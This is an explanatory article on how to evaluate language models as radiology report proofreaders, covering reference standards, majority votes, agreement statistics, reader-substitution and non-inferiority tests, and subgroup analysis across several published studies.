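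The choice of error types can also inflate a model's score. GPT-4o helped choose the error types in the New York study, so the test was unlikely to include any type that GPT-4o never detects.

Some differences between two reports are not errors. The published alphas and vote shares imply that two New York attendings picked at random disagreed about descriptions on 17% of reports, compared with 8% for findings and 9% for diagnoses. One attending dismissed a difference in wording because the terms were "often interchangeable". Verdone and colleagues regard such differences as subjective if they change neither the BI-RADS category nor the recommendation, and suggest training GPT-4o to mark them as possibly subjective. A yes-or-no question forces human readers to decide whether a matter of taste is an error, so they could have the same option.

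### Votes and ties

A majority vote corrects individual mistakes if each reader is more likely to be right than wrong about a given report and the readers err independently. Errors that most readers overlook break the first condition. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the evaluation from Kunming, three radiologists working alone searched 300 reports with 335 confirmed errors, and found and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would have caught only about 58%.

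A majority vote would therefore have discarded about 42% of the errors, and a model's flags on them would have counted as false alarms. A vote only on whether an error was present, regardless of category, would have discarded somewhat fewer.

Panels with an even number of readers can also tie. Verdone and colleagues left out the tied reports, five for findings, eight for descriptions and six for diagnoses. These are probably the hardest reports to judge, so leaving them out makes the model look better. GPT-4o's answer on a tied report always matches half the panel, so each tie could count as half a point. Scoring ties this way lowers its agreement from 90.5% to 88.5% for findings, from 78.3% to 76.0% for descriptions and from 90.4% to 88.0% for diagnoses.

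Voting had a larger effect at the Mayo Clinic, where three radiologists reviewed each report and more than 80% of the errors were noticed by only one of them. In one case, the first radiologist corrected a minor error in a sentence, the second added critical information that had been omitted, and the third changed nothing. Two reviewers who changed the same sentence counted as agreeing even if they changed it differently.

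The researchers attribute this to differences in reporting preferences and in how readily radiologists flag an error. But a lone flag may also mean that the other two radiologists missed an error. Someone has to review the flagged report again, because the votes alone are not enough to determine which explanation applies.

### A second look at the disputed reports

In one common method, readers label the reports independently and then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. This works well for oversights, because a reader who missed a swapped "left" and "right" will usually agree once a colleague points it out. But on matters of judgement, the more senior or more stubborn reader may simply prevail.

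In the second method, a third expert decides the disputed cases alone. This avoids the social pressure, but the decisions on all the hardest reports depend on one person's personal judgment. Both methods usually skip reports on which the first readers agreed, so the reference standard omits any error that those readers all missed.

It also matters which cases get a second reading. At the Mayo Clinic, the three most senior radiologists re-read every case that at least one reviewer had flagged as critical and decided by majority whether to keep the flag. Nobody re-read the other cases, so this procedure could lower the count of critical errors but hardly raise it.

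| Reports with a critical error | First review | After consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X drafts | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Signed reports | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The gap in critical error rates between drafts and signed reports barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, but the drafts went from having about 1.5 times as many critical errors as the signed reports to about 2.6 times as many. A hospital deciding whether to use the system could reach different conclusions from the two comparisons.

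### The model's F1 and the radiologists' agreement

The Kunming study used the consensus of two radiologists, with 18 and 21 years of experience, as its reference standard. Before they settled their differences, their positive agreement on which reports contained an error was 79% at the main hospital and 86% at a second one. Qwen3's F1 against the consensus at the main hospital was 0.94. Positive agreement and F1 look comparable because they are equal when one radiologist's readings serve as the reference standard for the other's.

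An example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows why positive agreement and F1 are the same. Two obstetricians judge 20 recordings of babies' heartbeats. The first calls six abnormal, and the second calls the same six and three others abnormal. Their positive agreement is 12/15, or 0.80. If the first obstetrician's answers are taken as correct, the second has a recall of 100%, a PPV of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. If the second's answers are taken as correct, the first has a recall of 67%, a PPV of 100% and the same F1.

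So Qwen3 agreed with the consensus more closely than the two radiologists had agreed with each other. It does not follow that Qwen3 is the better proofreader. The 79% compares two first attempts, each with its own slips, while the 0.94 compares one attempt with a corrected answer. A fairer comparison would score each radiologist's first labels against the consensus too, and the published figures allow an estimate:

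- The radiologists agreed on 97.93% of 95,582 reports, so they disagreed on about 1,980.
- With a positive agreement of 79.35%, they must both have flagged about 3,800.
- The consensus contains 4,431 faulty reports. If it kept every report that both had flagged and added none that neither had, it upheld about 630 of the disputed flags and rejected about 1,350.

On these assumptions, the radiologists' first labels have an F1 of about 0.89 against the consensus. Qwen3 is still ahead, but by 5 points instead of 15. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists, since they made the consensus.

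Qwen3's sensitivity of 0.99 means that it missed only about 45 faulty reports. It must therefore have flagged at least roughly nine in ten of the 630 reports that one radiologist had not flagged but the consensus then judged faulty. This suggests that the radiologists disagreed about these reports mostly because one of them had overlooked an error. Such oversights are easy to confirm once someone points them out, and a program should make fewer of them because it doesn't get tired.

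The 1,350 rejected flags are harder to explain. For each one, an experienced radiologist saw an error, then later either agreed there was none or deferred to the other radiologist. The researchers say that some labels for omissions and contradictions remain subjective. For those labels, a high F1 may partly reflect how well the model's instructions captured the two radiologists' conventions.

If a third expert had settled the 64 disputed reports in New York, PPV could have been anywhere from 49.5% to 81.5%. If that expert had upheld about one in three disputed flags, as happened in Kunming, PPV would have been about 60%.

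### Inferring the truth from the votes

A majority vote gives every reader the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each reader's reliability from the labels alone, without an answer key. It treats the true status of each report as unknown, along with each reader's sensitivity and specificity. A computer then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

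1. Take a provisional answer for each report (at first, the majority vote) and calculate each reader's sensitivity and specificity against it.
2. Use these to calculate the probability that each report contains an error. The probabilities become the new provisional answers.

The second step starts from the odds that a given report contains an error, P / (1 − P), where P is the prevalence of errors. It multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for each reader who flagged the report, and by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for each reader who did not.

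In an invented example, 5% of reports contain an error. Reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while readers B and C each have 60% and 95%. If only A flags a report, the odds that it contains an error are 0.05/0.95 × 0.90/0.01 × (0.40/0.95)² = 0.84, a probability of 46%. If B and C flag it and A does not, the probability is 43%. A majority vote would reject A's flag and accept B and C's, although A's is slightly more likely to be right.

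The reconstructed votes of the four New York attendings on inconsistent diagnoses are a small real example. They show only how many attendings flagged each report, so the method has to assume that all four are equally reliable. It estimates that each attending has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and that 15% of drafts contain an error. Since these attendings rarely flag a sound draft, a two-two tie probably means that two of them missed an error. The method gives each tied draft about an 83% chance of containing one.

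The six ties that Verdone and colleagues left out would then count as errors. GPT-4o flagged three of them, so its PPV would rise from 53% to 60%, but its recall would fall from 90% to 75%.

One reason to distrust this result is that the method assumes readers make mistakes independently of one another, given a report's true status. If that held here, about six drafts should have three votes for an error and about three should have two. In the reconstruction, one draft has three votes and six have two. The numbers are small, but so many even splits suggest a consistent difference of opinion, such as whether a complicated cyst belongs in BI-RADS 2 or 3. In that case, there may be no true status for the method to recover. The full version of the method, which uses each attending's individual votes, could show whether the same two attendings voted together each time.

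If several readers learned the same wrong rule, the method treats their agreement as a sign of reliability and gives them extra weight. The risk is greater when some of the readers are language models, because the model being tested may make the same mistakes and have them scored as correct.

### Disagreement about which errors matter

Experts who agree that a statement is wrong may still disagree about whether it matters. Corbière and colleagues had two of four radiologists read each of their 300 altered CT reports, log every error and mark as significant those that would change the patient's management or follow-up. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how two readers rank the reports by number of errors (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). It was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. On RadPref, a set of chest X-ray reports that three other radiologists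 had annotated, the figures were 0.89 and 0.77.

Part of the drop on the CT reports may come from the study's design. A radiologist logged an average of 2.6 errors per report but fewer than one significant error, so a single difference of opinion could change a report's rank. The number of planted errors also varied widely between reports, which spread out the totals and made them easier to rank.

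Corbière and colleagues built an automatic checker, RadMatch, and had radiologists review its decisions. The radiologists confirmed that 94% of the errors it counted were errors of some kind. But of the 100 it called significant, they accepted only 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and dismissed four.

At the Mayo Clinic, each radiologist scored each report as having a critical error, only minor errors, or no errors. Kendall's W for these scores was 0.44, which the researchers call moderate agreement, but random scores from three readers would give an average W of about 0.33. Residents also judged more errors to be clinically significant than senior radiologists did, so a panel with more residents would probably judge more errors in the same reports to be clinically significant.

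Experts are least consistent about whether an error is significant, which makes it hard to judge tools meant to flag only significant errors. The checking prompt that Kim and colleagues gave o3 avoids some of this problem by limiting flags to mistakes that all trained radiologists would recognise. Those flags are easier to defend, but under this rule the model must leave out a serious error if some radiologists would dispute it.

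Researchers can avoid building a single definition of a real error into the test by asking readers separately whether a statement is wrong and whether it would change what happens to the patient. If they publish each reader's answers, anyone can recalculate PPV under a stricter or looser definition. The Kunming researchers did not grade severity, so no one can recalculate their PPV of 0.90 for dangerous errors alone.

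## Whether unchanged agreement shows that the model can stand in for a reader

When Verdone and colleagues replaced each of their eight readers in turn with GPT-4o, the panel's agreement hardly changed, and they found no statistically significant difference. This does not show that GPT-4o can stand in for a radiologist, because small studies often miss real changes and a single poor reader has little effect on agreement in a panel of eight.

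### Why "no significant change" proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few reports, the test can easily miss a real difference, so a researcher who hopes to find none has a better chance with a smaller sample.

A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the model lowers agreement by more than a fixed margin. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in agreement excludes a drop that large. Testing too few reports widens the interval, which makes the model less likely to pass. In an equivalence test, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one that the model meets.

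The next table shows four invented results, judged with a margin of 0.05.

| Change in alpha (interval) | Significant change | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | No | No | No |
| −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.03 (−0.04 to −0.02) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | Yes | Yes | No |

The top two rows have the same estimate and the same significance test result, but only the narrower interval shows that the model is good enough. In the third row, the model is measurably worse than the readers, but by an amount the researchers had agreed to accept.

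The significance test in the New York study seems to have been especially weak. For the full panel of eight readers, the p-values are 0.875, 0.626 and 0.751, which are almost exactly 7/8, 5/8 and 6/8. For the separate panels of four attendings and four residents, all six p-values are within 0.006 of a multiple of one quarter. This pattern suggests that the random shuffling could produce only as many different results as the panel had readers. If so, the test could not give a p-value between 0 and 0.125 with eight readers, or between 0 and 0.25 with four, so it was very unlikely to give a significant result. For inconsistent descriptions, for example, the attendings' panel has a p-value of 0.499 even though its 95% interval, −0.157 to −0.018, excludes zero.

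### How a panel dilutes a poor reader

A panel's agreement is an average over pairs of readers. A panel of m readers has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each reader belongs to m − 1 of them. Replacing one reader therefore alters a share of

(m − 1) / [m(m − 1)/2] = 2/m

of the pairs and leaves the rest as they were. Averaged over all m possible swaps, this gives

change in the panel's agreement = (2/m) × (agreement between model and readers − agreement among readers).

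The formula is exact for percent agreement. Omar and colleagues derive the same result for alpha, where it is exact if the model flags as often as the readers do and approximate otherwise. If the model joins a panel of m readers as an extra reader, m of the m(m + 1)/2 pairs include the model, a share of 2/(m + 1).

| Human readers | Share of the model's shortfall that shows when it replaces one | Share that shows when it joins them |
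|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 10% | 9.5% |

With eight readers, the substitution gap is only a quarter of the model's true shortfall. Multiplying the New York gaps by four gives −0.016 for findings, −0.052 for descriptions and +0.008 for diagnoses. For descriptions, the readers had an alpha of 0.595 among themselves, so GPT-4o's agreement with a typical reader would be about 0.54. Multiplying the gap's interval by four gives a range of 0.45 to 0.63 for that agreement.

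That is still far better than guessing. A model that flagged descriptions at random, at the same rate as the readers, would have an alpha of about zero with each of them and would lower the panel's alpha by a quarter, from 0.595 to about 0.45. The lower end of the published interval is a drop of only 0.037, so the study rules out a model that guesses at random, but not one that is moderately worse than the readers.

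### The alternative annotator test

The test by Calderon and colleagues avoids dilution by comparing the model with one reader at a time. It counts the reports on which the model agrees with the remaining readers at least as well as the left-out reader does, and the reports on which the left-out reader agrees with them at least as well as the model does. A tie counts for both. A paired t-test checks whether the model's proportion of reports exceeds the left-out reader's proportion minus an allowance. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Because the t-test is run once for every reader, its threshold for significance is stricter than usual. The model passes if the result is significant for at least half of the readers.

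The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three readers and 50 to 100 items. They warn that a researcher could make a model look good by choosing weak readers, so they ask researchers to report how well the readers agree with each other alongside the result.

An allowance of 0.2 is far too large for rare errors, as the reconstructed votes of the four New York attendings on inconsistent diagnoses show. A system that never flags anything ties with an attending on every report that the attending also left unflagged. The attending does better only on the 9 or 10 of the 100 reports that the attending and at least two colleagues flagged. The system does better on reports that the attending flagged with the support of at most one colleague. The attending's lead is therefore at most 10 percentage points, half the allowance, and with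 100 reports that is small enough for the system to win against all four attendings. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for unevenly distributed labels, which a study of rare errors would need.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He and colleagues also replace each reader in turn, but require evidence of equivalence. The margin is difficult to choose, so they derive it from the readers. Two separate groups of people label the same items, and the margin is the difference between the groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5. The test draws a random sample of items several hundred times, each time comparing alpha for one of the groups with and without the model. Two one-sided t-tests check that agreement has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin, and the model passes if both are significant.

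A margin based on how much human groups differ can be too small, because two groups can have nearly the same alpha by chance. That leaves almost no room for the model to change alpha. For the fact-checking labels, the margin averaged 0.034 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030. GPT-4o mini failed even though alpha was 0.100 with it and 0.098 without it.

He and colleagues also ran the test on random labels. On the fact-checking data, these failed too, but they came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did (p = 0.155). Random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. The group had 43 members, so each swap affected only about 5% of the pairs, and the members hardly agreed with one another before any swap.

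Another weakness is that the t-tests treat every simulated alpha as a separate observation, so running more simulations can lower the p-value without any new labels. On the film ratings, the p-value tended to fall as the number of simulations rose. The margin is also not corrected for group size, although He and colleagues derive that a swap has less effect in a larger group. The test is therefore easier to pass with a large group.

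### The AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the alternative annotator test, published the AltRA-Test in November 2026. It tests only for non-inferiority and corrects for dilution. Each round of its bootstrap measures how much alpha changes when the model's label replaces one of k human labels on every report, where k is usually three. The test then adds the margin,

c × (3/k) × (1 − human alpha), with c = 0.1 by default.

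The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of several hundred rounds.

Dilution reduces the gap to about 2/k of the model's shortfall, and the factor 3/k reduces the margin at the same rate, so k cancels out. For a panel of any size, the model's alpha with a typical reader may therefore be at most 0.15 × (1 − human alpha) below the readers' own alpha. If the model flags as often as the readers, it may disagree with a reader up to 15% more often than two readers disagree with each other.

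The system that never flags anything fails this test. Replacing one of three attendings with it would lower alpha on the reconstructed votes for diagnoses from about 0.65 to 0.28, a drop of more than ten times the margin of 0.035. Alpha corrects for the chance agreement that arises when errors are rare, but the head-to-head counts in the alternative annotator test do not.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the true labels and could make the model more or less accurate than the readers. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test passed 98% of the models that were better than the readers and about 1% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better ones. At any given rate of wrongly passing worse models, it passed more of the better ones than either older test did. On real datasets, models that passed with 300 items usually also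 passed with about 100, hence the advice that 100 items often suffice.

Proofreading is harder to test than most of these tasks. When the simulated labels were yes or no, the test passed only 82% of the better models with 200 items, and fewer with 100. Omar and colleagues explain that two labels produce a lot of chance agreement, which makes the gap harder to detect. Rare errors increase chance agreement further, so a test of a proofreading model probably needs well over 200 reports.

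The test also becomes meaningless if the readers barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but they passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. The recommended minimum of 0.2 leaves some room for error. Neither dataset in the study by He and colleagues would have met it, with human alpha at 0.199 for the films and 0.098 for the fact-checking.

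One real dataset, a collection of small photographs, came with known correct labels. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across all datasets, models passed 71 times with the standard prompt, and in 49 of those cases the mixed panel agreed more than the human one. None of the datasets consisted of clinical reports.

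### The New York results against this margin

Verdone and colleagues published their study before this test existed, but their figures allow a rough check. For eight readers, the margin is 0.1 × 3/8 × (1 − alpha). The last column gives the estimated limit for a one-sided 5% test, assuming the gaps are normally distributed.

| Error type | Largest drop allowed | Observed change | Lower end of the 95% interval | Estimated one-sided limit |
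|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent findings | 0.009 | −0.004 | −0.019 | −0.015 |
| Inconsistent descriptions | 0.015 | −0.013 | −0.037 | −0.032 |
| Inconsistent diagnoses | 0.016 | +0.002 | −0.030 | −0.022 |

All three observed changes are within the margin, but their intervals extend well beyond it. The study therefore shows neither that GPT-4o is non-inferior nor that it is inferior. With only 100 reports, it was very unlikely to settle the question. If GPT-4o agreed with the readers exactly as well as they agreed with one another, a study would need roughly 350 to 520 such reports, depending on the type of error, for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority.

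This check is approximate. The AltRA-Test recalculates the margin in every round, but the table uses one fixed value. The test also replaces a randomly chosen label on each report, while the New York intervals are narrower because they come from averaging eight complete swaps. Omar and colleagues confirmed the correction for panel size in simulations with three to seven readers, not eight.

The value of c matters more than these details. They consider the default of 0.1 conservative for small samples, so a researcher could defend a somewhat larger value. GPT-4o would have needed a c of about 0.21 to pass on all three types of error, which means accepting about twice the default increase in disagreement. A researcher could choose that value for a weekly teaching summary, where a wrong flag does little harm, but would have to choose it in advance.

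### Comparing pairs of readers directly

The simplest way to avoid dilution is to keep the model out of the panel. Researchers can then compare the model's average agreement with the individual readers to the readers' average agreement with one another.

In 1976 the biostatistician G. W. Williams proposed an index that divides the newcomer's average agreement with the group's members by the members' average agreement with one another. An index of 1 means that the two averages are equal. Researchers who apply the index to image-analysis software have often accepted the software if the confidence interval reaches 1. This again makes it easier to pass in a small study, because small studies tend to have wider intervals.

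In 2001 Nancy Obuchowski, also a biostatistician, reversed the burden of proof in a method for deciding whether doctors could read scans on a screen instead of on film. The method compares how often two readers agree when both use film with how often they agree when one uses film and the other a screen. Screen and film count as interchangeable if the confidence interval for the loss of agreement is entirely below a limit set beforehand. A test of a proofreading model would use the model's answers in place of the screen readings.

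Both methods normally use percent agreement, which is a problem when errors are rare. The New York attendings agreed with one another on 91% of diagnoses, and a system that never flagged anything would agree with them on 85%. That system would have a Williams index of 0.93. Its loss of agreement would be 6 percentage points, so it would pass a test with a 10-point limit if the study were large enough. Using kappa or positive agreement instead would reveal the problem, because the system would score zero on both.

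In *From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for Chinese ultrasound reports. Three experienced radiologists planted 1,303 errors of six types in 1,050 of 1,500 error-free reports. The researchers trained seven open models on most of these reports and kept 300 for testing. Two senior radiologists, two attendings and two residents took the same test.

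The best of the trained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, had an average F1 of 0.739 over the six types of error. That is between the two senior radiologists, who scored 0.764 and 0.675, and far above the residents, who scored about 0.44. But the best trained models had kappas of only about 0.6 to 0.7 with the seniors, whose kappas with other radiologists were generally above 0.75.

One likely reason is that Qwen3-14B was good at different things. Its F1 was 0.92 for redundant text but only 0.42 for omissions, and an average hides these differences. A substitution test might also have hidden the shortfall. If Qwen3-14B's agreement with each reader were 0.1 lower than that of the reader it replaced, agreement across a panel of six would fall by only about 0.03. Lai and colleagues conclude that such models should support expert review, not replace it. However, the evidence on senior readers is thin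 because there were only two, which gives a single pair to compare.

*Evaluation of large language models for PI-RADS score extraction* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the agreement between individual pairs of graders. Three radiologists and two models graded 239 patients from the text of their prostate MRI reports. They used the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), which grades the suspicion of significant cancer from 1 to 5, much as BI-RADS does for the breast. The radiologists were an expert with more than 20 years of experience, a fellow with five and a resident with two. Although the task was grading rather than finding errors, agreement can be compared in the same way. The agreement figures are Gwet's AC1.

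| | Fellow | Resident | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Fellow | | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The resident, who had two years of experience, had an average agreement of 0.50 with the expert and the fellow, compared with about 0.41 for Gemini and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The Williams index, calculated from percent agreement with the same two readers, is 0.70 for Gemini and 0.68 for GPT-4o.

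Wen and colleagues also report an AC1 of 0.52 between the two models, which they describe as similar to the agreement among humans. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this figure is no evidence that either could replace a radiologist.

The table also shows that the result depends on which human reader Gemini is compared with. Gemini's agreement with the expert (0.49) is practically the same as the resident's (0.50) but well below the fellow's (0.68). Someone who wants to show that Gemini matches a human reader could report the resident's figure and leave out the fellow's. To prevent this, researchers should name the readers that the model is supposed to replace before the study starts.

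### When the model is better than the readers

All of these tests count disagreement with the readers against the model. A model that finds errors radiologists overlook will disagree with them on those reports, so it could fail because it is better than they are.

Replacing a reader with a more accurate model can raise the panel's agreement instead of leaving it unchanged. Suppose each reader judges 85% of reports correctly and mistakes are independent. Two readers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5% of the time. A model that is right on 95% of reports agrees with a reader 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or 81.5% of the time. Agreement rises because the model gives the correct answer more often, and the correct answer is the one each reader usually gives.

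A model that is more consistent than the readers passes a non-inferiority test but may fail an equivalence test. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their own test and left the margin unchanged, the share of better models that passed fell from 98% to 3%. Equivalence makes sense for a researcher who wants to imitate human opinions, including their variety, but a hospital would welcome a proofreader that was more consistent than its staff.

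The objection is stronger when readers tend to make the same mistake. In another simulation where they did, the AltRA-Test passed all of the better models if they shared the readers' tendency, but 91% if they did not. So the test mildly penalised models for avoiding a common mistake. The problem may be worse in proofreading, because oversights are so common. When the three Kunming radiologists worked alone, each missed between a third and just over half of the errors.

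Agreement statistics cannot distinguish a model that finds errors the panel missed from one that raises false alarms. Someone has to recheck the reports on which the model and the panel differ, ideally without knowing which of them flagged an error. In New York, one reader responded to GPT-4o's explanation with "I missed that!", but that report still counts against GPT-4o in the agreement figures because the readers had already given their answers.

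The prostate study also had a standard independent of the readers, because biopsies found significant cancer in 85 of the 239 men. Wen and colleagues used the biopsy results to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher grade than one without, counting ties as half. The AUC was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 0.81 for the resident, 0.86 for the fellow and 0.89 for the expert. GPT-4o agreed least with the senior radiologists, but by this measure it was slightly more accurate than the resident, although their intervals overlap.

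GPT-4o gave 147 men a grade of 4 or 5, and 77 of them had significant cancer. The expert gave those grades to only 115 men and found the same number of cancers. GPT-4o therefore raised 70 false alarms to the expert's 38, and at least some of its disagreement with the radiologists came from grading too many harmless findings as suspicious.

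## Whether the result holds across readers, error types, sites and repeated runs

A model can do well on average and still do badly for some readers, kinds of error or hospitals. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), the model Rad-Linter judged whether a report was consistent with a score for an abnormality, and it was right for 98.5% of report-score pairs. Accuracy was only 94.5% when every abnormality counted equally, so the model must have done worse on some of the less common ones.

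### Attendings and residents in New York

When Verdone and colleagues replaced each of their eight readers in turn with GPT-4o, alpha for inconsistent descriptions fell by only 0.013 on average. They then repeated the swaps separately among the four attendings and the four residents.

| Group and error type | Alpha among the humans | Change with GPT-4o (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings, findings | 0.813 | −0.026 (−0.071 to 0.010) | 0.748 |
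| Attendings, descriptions | 0.646 | −0.084 (−0.157 to −0.018) | 0.499 |
| Attendings, diagnoses | 0.648 | −0.051 (−0.133 to 0.019) | 0.494 |
| Residents, findings | 0.723 | +0.008 (−0.030 to 0.040) | 0.504 |
| Residents, descriptions | 0.586 | +0.010 (−0.040 to 0.054) | 1.000 |
| Residents, diagnoses | 0.518 | +0.042 (−0.017 to 0.096) | 0.250 |

The interval for attendings and descriptions lies entirely below zero, although Verdone and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no significant effect in either group. The measured drop in agreement, 0.084, also understates GPT-4o's shortfall, because replacing one of four readers changes only half of the pairs. The full shortfall was about twice as large, or 0.17. Two attendings agreed with an alpha of 0.65, while GPT-4o and an attending agreed with an alpha of about 0.48.

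The same arithmetic works for the other rows. It also gives the agreement between an attending and a resident, because 16 of the 28 pairs among the eight readers are mixed. The results are approximate because the calculation leaves out differences in how often each reader flagged an error.

| Error type | Two attendings | Attending and resident | Attending and GPT-4o | Two residents | Resident and GPT-4o |
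|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Descriptions | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

For descriptions, the two groups' figures of 0.48 and 0.61 average 0.54, the same as the figure for the full panel of eight. That average does not show the large difference between the two groups.

GPT-4o agreed with attendings about as well as a resident did on findings and diagnoses. It agreed with them less than a resident did on descriptions, although the interval for its agreement is wide (0.33 to 0.61) and includes the residents' 0.58.

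Whether resident-level agreement is good enough depends on what the model is used for. The New York tool is meant to give residents feedback that attendings have no time to give, and three of the four residents in the panel were in their first year. A first-year resident gains little from a second opinion from a reader at the same level about whether a BI-RADS term fits. If an attending still corrects every draft, an extra resident-level reader could help catch slips. A hospital that wants the model to take over part of the attending's check should compare it with attendings only.

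### How the interval and the p-value can disagree

The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples the reports but not the readers, so it estimates how much the change in alpha would vary if the same attendings judged another 100 reports of the same kind.

The permutation test, by contrast, apparently could not produce a p-value below 0.2, even for a model that contradicted the attendings on every report. Verdone and colleagues do not say what they shuffled, but this limit applies if they shuffled the names on whole sets of answers. Four attendings and GPT-4o make five sets, which can be arranged in 120 orders. Alpha ignores the order of the readers, however, so the result depends only on which set is labeled "GPT-4o". The real arrangement is one of these five possibilities, so the p-value is at least one in five.

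The published p-values suggest that the lowest possible value was 0.25 instead, so the procedure probably differed in some detail. A test of this kind needs at least 19 human readers plus the model to reach a p-value of 0.05.

A better version of the test shuffles answers within each report, swapping GPT-4o's answer with a randomly chosen attending's. With 100 reports, there are so many possible arrangements that a consistent difference can produce a very small p-value.

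The interval is therefore the better evidence here, but it treats the four attendings as fixed. To generalize to other attendings, researchers would also have to resample the readers, and with only four, the interval would probably be much wider.

### Nine comparisons in one table

The table gives nine results, covering three groups and three error types, and the one for attendings and descriptions is the most striking. If GPT-4o made no difference anywhere and the nine results were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The results overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower.

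The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For nine comparisons, it requires a 99.4% interval, which would run from about −0.18 to +0.01 and include zero. The shortfall among attendings is therefore a strong reason to run another test, but not proof. All three changes were negative for attendings and positive for residents, which is suggestive, but the same people judged the same reports each time, so the three changes are not independent.

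An interaction test directly tests whether two groups differ. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other is not enough to show that they do. For descriptions, the change was −0.084 for attendings and +0.010 for residents, a difference of −0.094. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.18 to −0.01, but they are not quite independent because both use the same reports and the same answers from GPT-4o. Verdone and colleagues could get a proper interval by recalculating the difference in every bootstrap draw.

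Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a study splits its reports into two equal halves, the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the overall result, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many reports. Researchers therefore do best to choose a few groups, and write down the margin for each, before they see any results. A group they notice afterwards can still be important, but they need to confirm the finding on new reports.

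### Testing each group separately

Omar and colleagues offer a version of the AltRA-Test that runs the ordinary test within each group. It draws panels only from that group's labels, so every report needs at least three labels from the group. Researchers can require the model to pass in every group or only in those they care about.

A simulation shows why the pooled test is not enough. The simulated readers are split into a larger and a smaller group, in ratios from 9:1 to 5:5, and each group has its own correct answer for every item. A model that follows the larger group usually passes, sometimes even if it makes somewhat more mistakes than the readers. A model that follows the smaller group rarely passes when the other group is much larger, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the readers. Residents are often easier to recruit than attendings, and a panel with more residents would favour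 a model that judges like a resident.

The New York figures allow a rough version of the group test. With four readers, the default margin is 0.1 × 3/4 × (1 − alpha).

- Among attendings, the largest acceptable drops are 0.014 for findings, 0.027 for descriptions and 0.026 for diagnoses. GPT-4o exceeded all three, so it would fail each time.
- Among residents, it would pass comfortably for diagnoses. The other two results are too close to call from rounded figures.

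Omar and colleagues also tried the group test on real data, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled. Of these, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

These narrow failures may be due to chance. In the basic simulation, a model that is better than the readers passes a single 100-item test 88% of the time. If 13 such tests were independent, it would pass all of them only 19% of the time. With 200 items per group, it would pass all 13 about 77% of the time. Requiring a pass in every group guards against hidden failures, but it also rejects many good models when the groups are small.

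### Too few errors of each type

Error types raise the same problem. GPT-4.1's results varied by error type in the study by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, which had 256 errors of each type, far more than most studies have.

With six example reports in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 84% of the 64 errors that Shen and colleagues had planted, but only 4 of the 8 insertions (wrong words added to the text). One senior radiologist found all eight, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.15). The Wilson interval for 4 out of 8 runs from 22% to 78%, so DeepSeek-R1 may miss most insertions or only a few. Shen and colleagues call these comparisons underpowered. A test would need roughly 40 insertions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 80%.

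Fifty cases per error type can be enough to detect differences between types when those differences are large. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, two radiologists checked 50 flagged reports for each type, and the share of flags they confirmed differed significantly between types (p < 0.05). The overall confirmation rate of 49.5% doesn't show these differences, and it depends on checking equal numbers of each type.

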